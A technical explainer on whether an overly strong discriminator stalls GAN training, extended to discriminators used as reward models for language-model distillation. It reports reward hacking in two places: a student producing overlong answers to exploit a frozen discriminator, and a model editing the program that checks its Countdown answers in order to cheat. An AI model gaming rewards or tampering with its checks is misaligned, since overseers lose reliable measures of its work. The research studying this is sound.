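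*A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues, 2021) raises a related objection. Training always uses finite sets of real and generated images, which almost never share an image. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets with no shared images is at its maximum, so if a constant divergence were enough to stop learning, no GAN of the original kind should have worked, yet some trained well. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) reports further cases in which GANs learned a distribution even though the divergence account predicted failure.

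Franceschi and colleagues trace the mismatch to the networks' alternating training. The generator's update depends on the slope of the current discriminator, which can be nonzero even when the divergence is constant. That slope depends on the discriminator's architecture and training, which the divergence leaves out.

This objection is convincing against using Theorem 2.3 alone to predict that GANs will fail. It doesn't refute Theorem 2.4, because that theorem's assumption is directly about the discriminator's values and slopes. If a GAN trains well, its discriminator doesn't meet that condition.

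### Too weak or too strong

Stopping the discriminator's training before its gradient disappears can leave the generator with a misleading gradient. The generator's loss approximates the Jensen–Shannon divergence only when the discriminator is close to optimal, so the gradient from a poor discriminator may have little to do with making the generator's images more realistic. Arjovsky and Bottou conclude that the updates will be either inaccurate or vanishingly small, and that users have to find a workable amount of discriminator training by trial and error. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) describes the same dilemma.

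*Wasserstein GAN* (2017) explains that the gradients become more reliable as the discriminator improves, but that the true gradient they approach is zero. This suggests changing what the discriminator measures. The paper replaces the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which keeps shrinking as the generated data gets closer to the real data.

*GAN Training Pitfalls* (Fuge, 2025) shows both kinds of failure in a toy example. The data is a ring of clusters of points, and the generator has to learn to cover every cluster. Fuge varied the learning rates and recorded how diverse the generated points were after 120 epochs.

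| Discriminator's learning rate | Discriminator's final loss (1.39 = guessing) | Diversity of generated points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times the generator's | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| One tenth of the generator's | 1.37 | 0.34 |

Both generators failed. The weak discriminator did hardly better than guessing, so it could give the generator little guidance. For comparison, a run that limited how steep the discriminator could become reached a diversity of about 4.6.

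The run with the strong discriminator does not test Theorem 2.4, because Fuge used a different generator loss, designed to avoid saturation, and the final loss of 0.39 is well short of perfect discrimination. The generator's learning rate was also ten times lower than in the other run, which may partly explain its failure.

### What "strong" means in the theorem

In the theorem, a strong discriminator is a near-optimal one. It must be close to a discriminator that separates this generator's current output from this reference data without error, and its output must be flat around the generated samples.

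Fuge writes that a discriminator can overpower a generator if it has a larger network, learns faster or gets a head start. Each of these can bring a discriminator closer to the condition in Theorem 2.4, but the theorem contains only ε and M, and neither measures the discriminator's size, knowledge or general ability.

A very small network could meet the condition by detecting a superficial difference, such as a faint mark on every generated image. An evaluator with expert knowledge of images might not meet it if its scores rose steadily as the generated images improved, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a generator to learn less from the expert.

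A near-optimal discriminator does no harm if its score still has a slope for the generator to follow. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* describes an image generator whose discriminator gets many updates for each generator update to keep it near its optimum. The generator outputs a direction in which to move a partly formed image, and the discriminator's score changes linearly with that direction. Even an optimal discriminator of this kind has a slope whenever the direction is wrong.

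With 16 discriminator updates per generator update, this training reduced the model's FID from 8.26 to 3.63. FID measures the difference between generated and real images, so lower is better. Training the discriminator less, with 8 updates, caused training to break down and the FID to rise to about 295. With 32 updates, the FID was 3.68 and learning was slower.

The theorem also assumes that the generator learns from a gradient that passes through the discriminator. This works for images, whose pixel values can change by small amounts, but not for text, which is made of discrete tokens. The theorem therefore does not directly cover text generators trained with a policy gradient.

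## Whether the discriminator's strength or the loss function is to blame

The size of the generator's update depends on the slope of its loss, not on how high the loss is. When the discriminator gives an image almost no chance of being real, the generator's loss is near its worst value, but the loss can be flat there, so the gradient can vanish.

The original loss, log(1 − D), is nearly flat where D is close to 0. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the generator minimise −log D instead. Both losses fall as D rises, so both favour images that the discriminator takes for real. The table compares them at several values of a, the discriminator's score before the sigmoid function turns it into D. The slopes are absolute values, taken with respect to a.

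| Score a | D | log(1 − D) | Slope | −log D | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9933 | −5.01 | 0.9933 | 0.007 | 0.0067 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | −0.007 | 0.0067 | 5.01 | 0.9933 |
| −10 | 0.000045 | −0.00005 | 0.000045 | 10.00 | 0.99995 |

The slope of the alternative loss is 1 − D, compared with D for the original. At a score of −10, the alternative's slope is about 22,000 times larger. The alternative loss goes flat only when the generator is already fooling the discriminator.

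Researchers call −log D the non-saturating loss. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* points out that the original GAN experiments used it and later work made it the default, so many criticisms of "standard" GANs apply only to the minimax loss.

The choice of loss can greatly change the generator's gradient even when the discriminator is optimal. In the earlier example of two normal distributions with centres 10 apart, the optimal discriminator's score is a straight line with a slope of size 10. At the centre of the generator's output, the gradient is 2 × 10⁻²¹ with the log(1 − D) loss and almost exactly 10 with the −log D loss. The discriminator is the same in both cases, so its strength alone can't explain the vanishing gradient.

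### What the alternative costs

The non-saturating loss can instead make the gradient too large when the distributions are narrow. If the two distributions have standard deviation σ and their centres are a distance t apart, the slope of the optimal score has size t/σ². For centres 1 apart, the slope is 1 when σ is 1, but 10,000 when σ is 0.01.

Arjovsky and Bottou worked out what this loss minimises. Their Theorem 2.5 assumes that both distributions have densities and that the discriminator is optimal for the current generator. The generator's gradient is then

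gradient of average −log D = gradient of [KL(p_gen‖p_data) − 2 JSD]

This follows from writing −log D as log((1 − D)/D) − log(1 − D). For the optimal discriminator, (1 − D)/D equals p_gen/p_data, which gives the KL term. The remaining term, −log(1 − D), is the original loss with its sign reversed.

The minus sign means that part of the update pushes the two distributions apart, but it can't reverse the push on any one image. The KL term contributes the full slope of the score and the JSD term subtracts a fraction D of it, leaving a fraction 1 − D, which is never negative.

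The KL term has a more serious effect. Suppose again that 80% of real images show cats and 20% show dogs. A generator that produces only cats has a KL divergence of log(1/0.8), or 0.22. If even a few of a generator's images could never occur in the real data, the divergence is infinite. The loss therefore penalizes implausible images severely but barely penalizes missing a whole category. Arjovsky and Bottou think this explains why GANs often produce good-looking images with too little variety, a failure known as mode dropping.

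Their Theorem 2.6 concerns nearly perfect discriminators. At each generated image, a perfect discriminator has a value of 0 and a slope of 0. Suppose the actual discriminator D has a random error ε in its value and a random error r in its slope. Both errors are normally distributed around 0, and they are independent of each other and from one image to the next. The slope of log D is the slope of D divided by D, so the generator's gradient depends on the ratio r/ε.

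A ratio of two such errors follows a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that its variance is infinite. About 6% of standard Cauchy draws exceed 10 in absolute value, and about one in 1,600 exceeds 1,000. Averaging over more images does not help, because the average of independent Cauchy draws is as widely spread as a single draw. Capping the size of the updates does not help either, because positive and negative values are equally likely, so the capped updates average to zero and give the generator no direction.

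That conclusion depends heavily on the errors being independent, and Arjovsky and Bottou concede that this assumption is too strong. A discriminator's slope is the rate at which its value changes, so errors in the two can't be unrelated. In the example with two normal distributions, the slope always points towards the real data.

They therefore repeated their frozen-generator experiment with −log D. This time the gradient quickly grew and became noisier, except when the generator had already converged. The resulting updates made the images clearly worse. This is good evidence that the updates become unstable, but not that they average to zero.

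A discriminator can still become too strong under the non-saturating loss. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* compared different numbers of discriminator updates per generator update on artificial data. Five updates did not make the gradient vanish, but 100 gave worse results than 1, 5 or 10.

### A critic with limited steepness

*Wasserstein GAN* presents the strongest objection to the idea that a discriminator can be too good. It replaces the discriminator with a critic, a network that returns an unrestricted score f instead of a probability, and trains it to estimate the Wasserstein distance. If two distributions are piles of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves.

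In the earlier example with all the real data at 0 and all the generated data at t, the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at log 2 until t reaches 0. The Wasserstein distance is |t|, because all the generated data has to move that far to match the real data. When the generator moves its output from 4 to 3, the distance also falls from 4 to 3.

Computing the distance directly is impractical for images, but it has an equivalent form that a network can approximate:

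W = largest possible value of (average f over real data − average f over generated data)

Here f can be any function whose steepness never exceeds 1. Under this restriction, called a Lipschitz constraint, the scores of two points can't differ by more than the distance between the points. In the example, f(0) − f(t) can be at most |t|. To reach that maximum, f has to change at a rate of 1 all the way from 0 to t, so the best critic slopes along the entire path the generator has to travel. More training brings the critic closer to this straight line, and *Wasserstein GAN* concludes that one "can (and should)" train it to optimality.

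Limiting the critic's scores instead of its steepness would bring the old problem back. If f had to stay between −1 and 1, the best critic would give 1 at 0 and −1 at t, a difference of 2 however far apart the points were. It could drop abruptly from one value to the other and be flat on both sides of the drop.

This is a counterexample to the general claim that a near-optimal evaluator stops giving a useful gradient. The method is harder to put into practice, because a neural network's steepness is not limited by default. *Wasserstein GAN* limits it by keeping each of the critic's weights between −0.01 and 0.01, which the paper calls a "clearly terrible way" to enforce the limit. Too wide a range makes the critic slow to train, and too narrow a range can make gradients vanish inside a deep critic.

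The Wasserstein GAN worked better than an ordinary GAN with the non-saturating loss when researchers trained three generator designs on photographs of bedrooms. Both methods did well with a standard design. The Wasserstein GAN also learned with the other two designs, while the ordinary GAN failed to learn with one and produced too little variety with the other.

A later version, WGAN-GP, replaced the limits on weights with a gradient penalty:

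penalty = average of (steepness of f − 1)²

WGAN-GP averages its penalty over random points on lines between real and generated images. *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019) explains that the best critic has a steepness of exactly 1 on lines that join suitably matched pairs of these images. WGAN-GP does not match the pairs, so its penalty only approximates this condition.

### Whether the distance matters

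The critics in these methods are not close to optimal, so the methods' success does not show that near-optimal critics work in practice. In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) took two fixed sets of 10,000 small images and computed the true distance between them, 41.21. They then trained a WGAN-GP critic for 300,000 updates. Its estimate, adjusted for the critic's steepness, was about a tenth of the true value. In ordinary training, a critic typically gets ten updates or fewer before the generator changes.

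Another method estimated the distance between small batches of images more accurately than WGAN-GP but generated blurrier faces. By this measure, a batch of blurry averaged images can even be closer to the dataset than a batch of real images from it. Stanczuk and colleagues attribute WGAN-GP's success to well-chosen training settings and the limit on the critic's steepness.

*Many Paths to Equilibrium* supports this by adding the same gradient penalty to a GAN with the non-saturating loss. On real images, this combination performed about as well as WGAN-GP while using only one discriminator update per generator update instead of five. The penalty therefore helps even without the Wasserstein distance.

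Even without a gradient penalty, the non-saturating loss could solve a problem on which the divergence gives no gradient. The researchers placed the real data along one line and the generator's output along another in a high-dimensional space, and the generator still moved onto the data. The fit got worse as the number of dimensions grew, and gradient penalties improved it.

Limiting the discriminator's steepness also changes how the loss behaves. Qin, Mitra and Wonka (2018), in *How does Lipschitz Regularization Influence GAN Training?*, point out that the limit keeps the scores of different images within a narrow range, and any smooth loss is nearly a straight line over a narrow enough range. On a collection of celebrity faces, the slope of the non-saturating loss varied between about 0 and 1 under a loose limit, but only between 0.498 and 0.502 under the tightest. Even unusual losses,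 such as a cosine, then worked about as well as the standard ones.

To separate the two effects, Qin and colleagues rescaled the loss without changing the limit on the discriminator's steepness. Results got worse when the rescaled loss curved strongly over the range of scores. When it was nearly straight, training succeeded under a wide range of steepness limits. This suggests that much of the benefit of limiting steepness comes from keeping scores away from the flat parts of the loss, so it is hard to blame either the discriminator or the loss alone. *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019) similarly found that the original GAN loss behaves well once a penalty limits the discriminator's steepness.

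### Noise, and stopping at the right place

Arjovsky and Bottou proposed adding random noise to both real and generated images. In the example with points at 0 and t, normally distributed noise turns each point into a bell curve. If the points are 1 apart, noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives the original loss a gradient of 0.38 at the centre of the generator's curve. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the gradient is only about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. The noise has to be roughly as large as the gap between the points, so they suggest starting with a lot of noise and gradually reducing it.

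Their Theorem 3.3 explains why this can work:

W(real, generated) ≤ 2√V + 2C√JSD(noisy real, noisy generated)

V is the variance of the noise, and C is the diameter of a ball that contains all the noisy data. If training makes the noisy distributions match and then reduces the noise, both terms shrink, so the original distributions must move closer together.

Even with a usable slope, training may not settle. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, studied the same example with a discriminator whose score is ψ times x, so that ψ is its slope. With very small updates, t² + ψ² stays constant, and t and ψ circle the solution forever. The discriminator gets steeper as the generator approaches its target of 0 and is steepest when the generator arrives, so the generator overshoots.

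The Wasserstein version has a similar problem. The optimal critic's slope jumps between −1 and 1 whenever the generator crosses 0. Mescheder and colleagues found that training converges if the critic is always optimal, but generally not if the critic gets a fixed number of updates per generator update. WGAN-GP did not converge in this example either, because its penalty pushes the critic's slope towards a magnitude of 1 even when the generator has already reached the data.

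They recommend a penalty that pulls the slope towards zero instead:

penalty = (γ/2) × average of (steepness of the score)²

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty. R1 takes the average over real images, and R2 takes it over generated images. Mescheder and colleagues proved that, under some further assumptions, training with either version converges if it starts close enough to the solution and takes small enough steps. A flat discriminator is a problem while the generator's output is far from the data, but it is desirable once the output matches the data.

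### A simpler modern GAN

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) combined these ideas in R3GAN. Its discriminator learns from pairs of one real and one generated image, and the loss depends on the difference between their scores, as it does for a reward model. R3GAN uses both the R1 and R2 penalties because the guarantee for either alone applies only near the solution.

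They tested the combination on artificial images of 1,000 different kinds:

| Loss | R1 only | R1 and R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | Training diverged | 693 kinds produced |
| Paired | Training diverged | All 1,000 kinds produced |

With R1 alone, the discriminator's slope at generated images exploded. Huang and colleagues explain that early in training, a penalty on real images does little to restrain a powerful discriminator on generated ones. So a strong discriminator can also cause harm by being too steep. In this experiment, the second penalty made training stable, and the paired loss restored the variety.

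On a standard set of face photographs, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a leading earlier GAN. The new loss directly accounted for only part of this improvement. In shorter runs, removing StyleGAN2's special techniques raised its FID from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss and penalties then lowered it to 11.65, and a more modern network design lowered it further to 7.05. Huang and colleagues argue that they could change the design only because the new loss had made training stable. They did not test R3GAN on large images from ImageNet or on generating images from text.

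R3GAN's discriminator has 23 million parameters, about as many as its generator and nearly as many as StyleGAN2's discriminator, so R3GAN's training stability does not come from using a small discriminator.

### Strength and flatness

A GAN's generator stops learning when the loss is flat around the images it currently produces. A stronger discriminator causes this under log(1 − D), because its growing confidence moves the scores of those images onto the flat part of the loss. Under −log D, the same confidence tends to produce large and unstable updates. If the critic's steepness is suitably limited, a better critic can give the generator a better gradient.

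A discriminator's accuracy does not determine its slope, either. Franceschi and colleagues point out that the training loss evaluates the discriminator at only a finite number of images. Many discriminators can be equally optimal on those images but have quite different slopes around them, and some of those slopes are useless to the generator.

A discriminator can also be flat because it is weak. If it gives every image a probability of ½, it has learned nothing about the difference between real and generated images, and its slope is zero everywhere.

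## Discriminators as reward models for text

The theorem about near-perfect discriminators does not apply directly to text, because text consists of discrete tokens. A language model's probabilities vary smoothly with its parameters, but generating text requires sampling a token from those probabilities, and the chain rule does not work through that sampling step. The generator therefore receives no gradient from the discriminator, only a score for its text, which training uses as the reward in a policy gradient.

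A policy gradient gives no learning signal when all the answers in a group get the same score. A discriminator that recognises the generator's answers almost perfectly can still assign them different scores, so it can still provide a signal.

Arjovsky and Bottou's argument about thin sets also fails for text, at least in its exact form. The softmax function never returns zero, so a language model gives every string some probability. If the reference text comes from another language model, the two distributions overlap everywhere.

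The overlap between the teacher and student distributions may be too small to matter in practice. Suppose that the tokens in a typical teacher answer are, on average, about 11% more probable under the teacher than under the student (a factor of e^0.1). Over 300 tokens the factor grows to e^30, or about ten trillion, so a discriminator that knew both distributions would almost never be wrong. Near-perfect discrimination is therefore possible for text too, and the important question is how it affects the reward.

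### Early text GANs

*SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) treated the text generator as a reinforcement-learning policy and the discriminator's score as its reward. A discriminator can score only a complete text, which gives no guidance on single words, so SeqGAN completes the text several times from a given point and averages the scores. If four completions of "The cat" score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, the token "cat" receives a reward of 0.3. *Neural Text Generation* (2018), a survey, described the results as promising and noted that several groups had built on them.

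Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) write in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* that SeqGAN and its successors MaliGAN and LeakGAN trained unstably and tended to produce the same few texts. These models generally did worse than models trained to predict the next word. Wu and colleagues attribute these problems to discrete tokens, which interrupt the gradient, and add that researchers had tried the approach only on small models.

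Newer methods probably get better results because the student is already a competent language model when training starts, so a handful of its answers will usually include some that are clearly better than others. Discrete tokens can't be the whole explanation for the weaker results of older methods, because newer methods have the same problem and use the same workaround.

### Generative Adversarial Distillation

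Chi and colleagues at Microsoft revived the idea in November 2025 with Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, answered about 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The students were Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, with an extra layer that turns the network's state after the last token into a single score D. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from the teacher (y_T) and one from the student (y_S):

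loss = −log σ(D(y_T) − D(y_S))

Here σ is the sigmoid function. The loss is 0.13 if the teacher's answer leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two.

Each training step goes as follows:

1. The student writes eight answers to each prompt.
2. The discriminator scores them, and GRPO uses the scores as rewards to update the student.
3. The discriminator trains on eight pairs, each of which sets one of the student's answers against the same teacher answer.

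The teacher's answer affects the student only through the discriminator's training. GRPO compares the student's answers with one another, so the update does not depend on how far they all fall short of the teacher's.

Before this loop begins, both models warm up for one pass through the data. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers, and the discriminator learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. Two passes of adversarial training follow.

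Chi and colleagues evaluated the students by having GPT-4o write its own answer to each test prompt and then mark both answers out of ten. The score is the student's share of the total marks, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. The table gives scores on held-out LMSYS prompts, where GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7.

| Student | Before training | Fine-tuned on teacher's answers | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
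| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD beat fine-tuning for every student. On three other sets of prompts, fine-tuning helped the Qwen models little or hurt them, while GAD still produced gains. In almost all comparisons, human judges preferred GAD's answers more than half the time. However, GPT-4o's scores may partly reflect answer length. The 14-billion-parameter student's answers to LMSYS prompts averaged 439 tokens after GAD, compared with 319 after fine-tuning and 329 for the teacher.

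The discriminator has to keep learning as the student changes. In one experiment, Chi and colleagues fine-tuned the student, trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes through the data, and then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward model. After about 300 steps, the student was hacking the reward with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. The frozen discriminator had learned to recognise the earlier student's answers and had not been trained on the new ones. When the discriminator kept training, GAD showed no sign of reward hacking over thousands of steps.

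### What the best score measures

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, which researchers at Meta published in September 2026, derives the score that GAD's discriminator would learn if it had unlimited data and could represent any function:

D*(x, y) = log [P_teacher(y | x) / P_student(y | x)] + c(x)

The term c(x) shifts the rewards of all answers to a prompt equally, so it has no effect on GRPO. The rest of the reward is a log ratio, which is high for answers that the teacher gives much more often than the student. An ordinary GAN's optimal discriminator computes the same ratio before applying the sigmoid, and SPIN builds a similar ratio into its loss.

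The paper illustrates this with a prompt that has two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time, and the student gives it 20% of the time. A random training pair contains a teacher's A and a student's B with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a teacher's B and a student's A with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A therefore wins 16 times as often as B, so its score under the Bradley–Terry formula is log 16, or 2.77, higher than B's.

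*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) shows that a student trained to maximise this log ratio minimises KL(student‖reference), the divergence of its answers from the reference answers. Unlike the Jensen–Shannon divergence, this divergence does not level off as the two distributions move apart. In theory, a discriminator closer to its optimum therefore gives a text generator a better reward.

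This depends on using the score itself rather than its sigmoid. Two student answers with log ratios of −25 and −35 have scores that differ by 10, which is a clear preference. The sigmoid turns them into probabilities of about 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻¹⁵, and the difference almost disappears. GRPO can recover it by dividing by the standard deviation, but some variants omit that step. As with images, the harm from a confident discriminator depends heavily on the reward function.

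The log ratio, like the non-saturating GAN loss, does little to stop the student from leaving out whole kinds of answer. Chi and colleagues saw this in a toy experiment where the teacher's distribution had several peaks and the student's could have only one. The GAD student's distribution settled on a peak it could reach, while the fine-tuned student's spread across all of them.

### Keeping old answers

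The optimal discriminator's score has the student's probability in its denominator, so the discriminator's target changes whenever the student does. If the student stops making some mistake for a while, the discriminator no longer gets training examples of it and may stop penalising it.

The Meta researchers therefore keep the 4,096 most recent comparisons, which go back about 16 steps, and draw half of each discriminator batch from them. The student still trains only on its new answers. Suppose that in the example, earlier versions of the student gave A half the time. The discriminator then trains on a mixture in which A makes up 35% of the student answers. The difference in score between A and B falls from 2.77 to log 7.43, or 2.01, so the student's latest shift towards B has less effect on the discriminator's scores.

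The smaller difference would not affect GRPO if there were only two kinds of answer, because dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages in both cases. When there are more than two, the old comparisons can change the relative distances between scores, or even their order.

The table gives average scores over four sets of prompts, as marked by three different judges. Scores are comparable only within a row.

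| Student | Judge | Fine-tuned | GAD | GAD with old answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3.5 27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Old answers helped by one to two points in every row. The researchers trained each method three times per student, so this is better evidence than a single run.

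In one of the runs, the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above the student's 89% of the time on average with ordinary GAD and 90% with old answers. With old answers, the figure also varied less and fell below 50% once instead of six times. The better student therefore learned from a slightly more accurate and steadier discriminator, but a single run isn't enough to show that this caused the gain.

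### Does a stronger discriminator teach less?

Chi and colleagues tested several changes to the balance between the two models. The last column averages the three other sets of prompts.

| Student | Change | LMSYS | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No warm-up for the student | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No warm-up for the discriminator | 49.0 | 47.7 |
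| Qwen2.5 7B | 14B discriminator | 50.5 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | None | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 7B discriminator | 47.8 | 46.9 |

They suspect that discrimination was too easy in the run without the student's warm-up. This is the closest language-model parallel to the problem Arjovsky and Bottou described, but scores dropped by only 1.1 points on LMSYS and 0.3 elsewhere. Leaving out the discriminator's warm-up lowered scores more, so in this comparison an undertrained discriminator did more damage than an overpowering one.

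The experiment is weak evidence even for this reading. A student that skips the warm-up also misses a full pass of training on the teacher's answers, which would lower its score whatever the discriminator did. Chi and colleagues don't report the discriminator's accuracy in these runs, so the claim that it was too strong is a conjecture. The larger discriminators did no better than the standard ones, and perhaps slightly worse, but they also no longer started as copies of the student.

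The differences are also small compared with the uncertainty. Each figure comes from one selected checkpoint and is reported without a margin of error. In Chi and colleagues' results, GAD beat fine-tuning by 1.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on LMSYS prompts. When the Meta researchers repeated the comparison, the lead was 0.1, 0.2 or 1.8 points, depending on the judge. A one-point difference between two versions of GAD is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

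In another test, *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) used a discriminator's score to train a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm from images and instructions. With 100 discriminator updates per step, the discriminator soon reached 99.8% accuracy, and the robot's success rate stayed near its starting level of 26%. The discriminator may have been too strong, but weakening it to an accuracy of 70% to 80% did not raise the success rate. The rate rose to 69% only in a later run with a much higher learning rate for the robot's model. Several settings changed between these runs, so they don't isolate any one cause, but weakening the discriminator was not enough.

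Learning continued in the language experiment where the discriminator became strongest. Wu and colleagues' method, SGALM, uses a single model, Qwen2.5 3B, as both generator and discriminator. The generator reads four examples from a training set and writes a new question and answer. The discriminator reads an example and has to reply "Real" or "Fake". Its score is the probability of "Real" divided by the combined probability of "Real" and "Fake".

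Before training, the model gave both real and generated examples an average score of about 0.99. After one round, real examples scored above 0.9 and generated ones below 0.2. Real examples that the model had never seen scored about as high as those in its training set, so it had not merely memorised them. Wu and colleagues could not identify what distinguished the generated examples from the real ones.

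Such an imbalance would be expected to cause problems in an image GAN, especially with the saturating log(1 − D) loss that SGALM uses. But SGALM's generated examples still had different scores, and Wu and colleagues standardised the rewards within each batch. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 68.0% to 72.7%, compared with 68.6% for ordinary fine-tuning and 69.3% for SPIN. Training only the generator role gave 70.6%, and training only the discriminator role gave 69.8%. With margins of about 1.2 points on each figure, the gain over the starting model is fairly secure, but the ranking of the variants is less certain.

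### Separating pairs without ranking answers

The log ratio describes an ideal discriminator. A real one can reach a low loss while giving GRPO little training signal, because GRPO learns from differences between the scores of the student's answers. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a given teacher score and average student score, GAD's loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same.

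For example, suppose the teacher's answer scores 2. If two student answers both score 0, the average loss is 0.13. If they score 1 and −1, the average loss rises to 0.18. The loss doesn't directly reward the discriminator for ranking one student answer above another. The discriminator learns to do so only because some kinds of answer come from the teacher more often than others.

In a full GAD run with a 3-billion-parameter student, Cui and colleagues found that about 8.5% of groups were flat, meaning that the spread of their scores was less than 15% of the overall spread. The share was nearly the same early, midway and late in training, so the problem was not limited to the first steps, when the teacher and student differ most. Doubling the number of answers per prompt hardly helped in a similar run.

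One paper added a term to the discriminator's loss that pushes each group's scores towards a bell-shaped distribution, then exaggerated the larger score differences before computing advantages. Together, the changes raised the LMSYS score from 48.4 to 50.2. The first change alone lowered it to 47.5 after one pass of adversarial training but raised it after two. Some groups do have nearly identical scores, but spreading those scores out does not fully explain the improvement.

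### A critic that can call a tie

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) let the discriminator reason in writing before it decides. In their method, RARO, one model answers questions and also acts as a critic. The critic sees an expert's answer and the model's answer, without labels, and either guesses which is the expert's or declares a tie.

For the mathematics problems, the critic receives a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for calling a tie and 0 for picking the other answer. A blind guess would earn 0.5 on average, so calling a tie is better unless the critic has more than a 55% chance of being right. The answering role receives 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and 0.6 if the critic calls a tie.

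Learning stops if this critic becomes too weak. When Cai and colleagues removed the critic's written reasoning, it called a tie every time, so every answer earned a reward of 0.6 and the model had nothing to learn from. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 35.9% accuracy on DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems, compared with 41.3% for the full method. Removing the store of old answers instead lowered accuracy to 35.4%, because the model cycled through tricks that the critic had forgotten until the critic again defaulted to ties.

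The rewards of both roles oscillated during training on poetry. Cai and colleagues compare this to image GANs, in which a powerful discriminator can focus on temporary quirks in the generator's output. They did not test whether a weaker critic would have prevented the oscillation.

### The ceiling

All these methods reward resemblance to a reference, so, as with SPIN, a student that matches its teacher has nothing left to learn. The 14-billion-parameter GAD student scored 52.1 against its teacher's 51.7, but the difference is too small to count as overtaking it. A student could also score slightly higher than its teacher by giving only the teacher's most typical answers and avoiding its occasional poor ones.

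RARO shows how much a model can learn from reference answers without a verifier, and how far this falls short of training with one. The table gives accuracy, except for poetry, where it gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

| Task | Fine-tuned on expert answers | RARO | Trained with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle (1.5B) | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
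| DeepMath (7B) | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry (7B) | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

A discriminator may also learn the reference's style without learning what makes it correct. Damani and colleagues trained a model to repair faulty programs, with human repairs as the reference. With only the discriminator's reward, the model learned to make small, human-looking edits but did not fix more programs. With only a verifier's reward, it fixed more programs but tended to rewrite them from scratch.

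Their method, VARL, multiplies the two rewards, so an answer gets no reward unless it passes the tests, and a passing answer gets a higher one if it looks human. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as much as with the verifier alone, and the edits stayed small. Damani and colleagues update the discriminator only when its accuracy falls below 80%, to keep it from becoming too strong. They report no run without this limit, so its effect is unknown.

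In a story-writing task, a discriminator that read whole stories relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories swung back and forth during training. Having the discriminator read short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead removed that cue and made training steadier.

The combination can also keep a model from cheating its verifier. In a version of Countdown where the model can edit the program that checks its answer, training on the verifier alone led it to cheat almost every time. With VARL, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as typical of the model. About 10% of the reference answers also involved cheating, so the discriminator's examples did not have to be perfect, but most had to show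 the intended behaviour.

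## Accurate evaluators that give no usable signal

An evaluator can rank every answer correctly and still give a generator almost nothing to learn from. In reinforcement learning, this happens when the evaluator gives nearly the same score to all the generator's likely answers, because every advantage is then close to zero. A GAN has the equivalent problem when the loss is flat around its generated images.

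### Accuracy and reward variance

Razin and colleagues separate accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, from reward variance. They define reward variance as the average squared distance between an answer's score and the mean score, taken over the answers that the generator writes to a given prompt:

reward variance = average of (R − mean of R)²

Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn answers. It does not measure whether the better answer gets the higher score.

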